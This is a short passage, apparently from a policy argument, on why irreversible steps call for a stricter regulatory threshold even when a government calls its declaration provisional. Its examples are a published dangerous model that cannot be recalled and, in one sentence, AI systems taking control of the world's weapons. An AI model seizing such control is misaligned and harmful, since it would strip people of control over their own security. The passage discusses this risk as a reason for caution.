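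Some steps cannot be reversed. A government can reopen an inspectorate, but it cannot recall a dangerous model that a developer has published, because anyone may have a copy. If AI systems have taken control of the world's weapons, people may not be able to take it back. A promise to reconsider is useless for such steps, so the stricter threshold should apply even if the government has called its declaration provisional.
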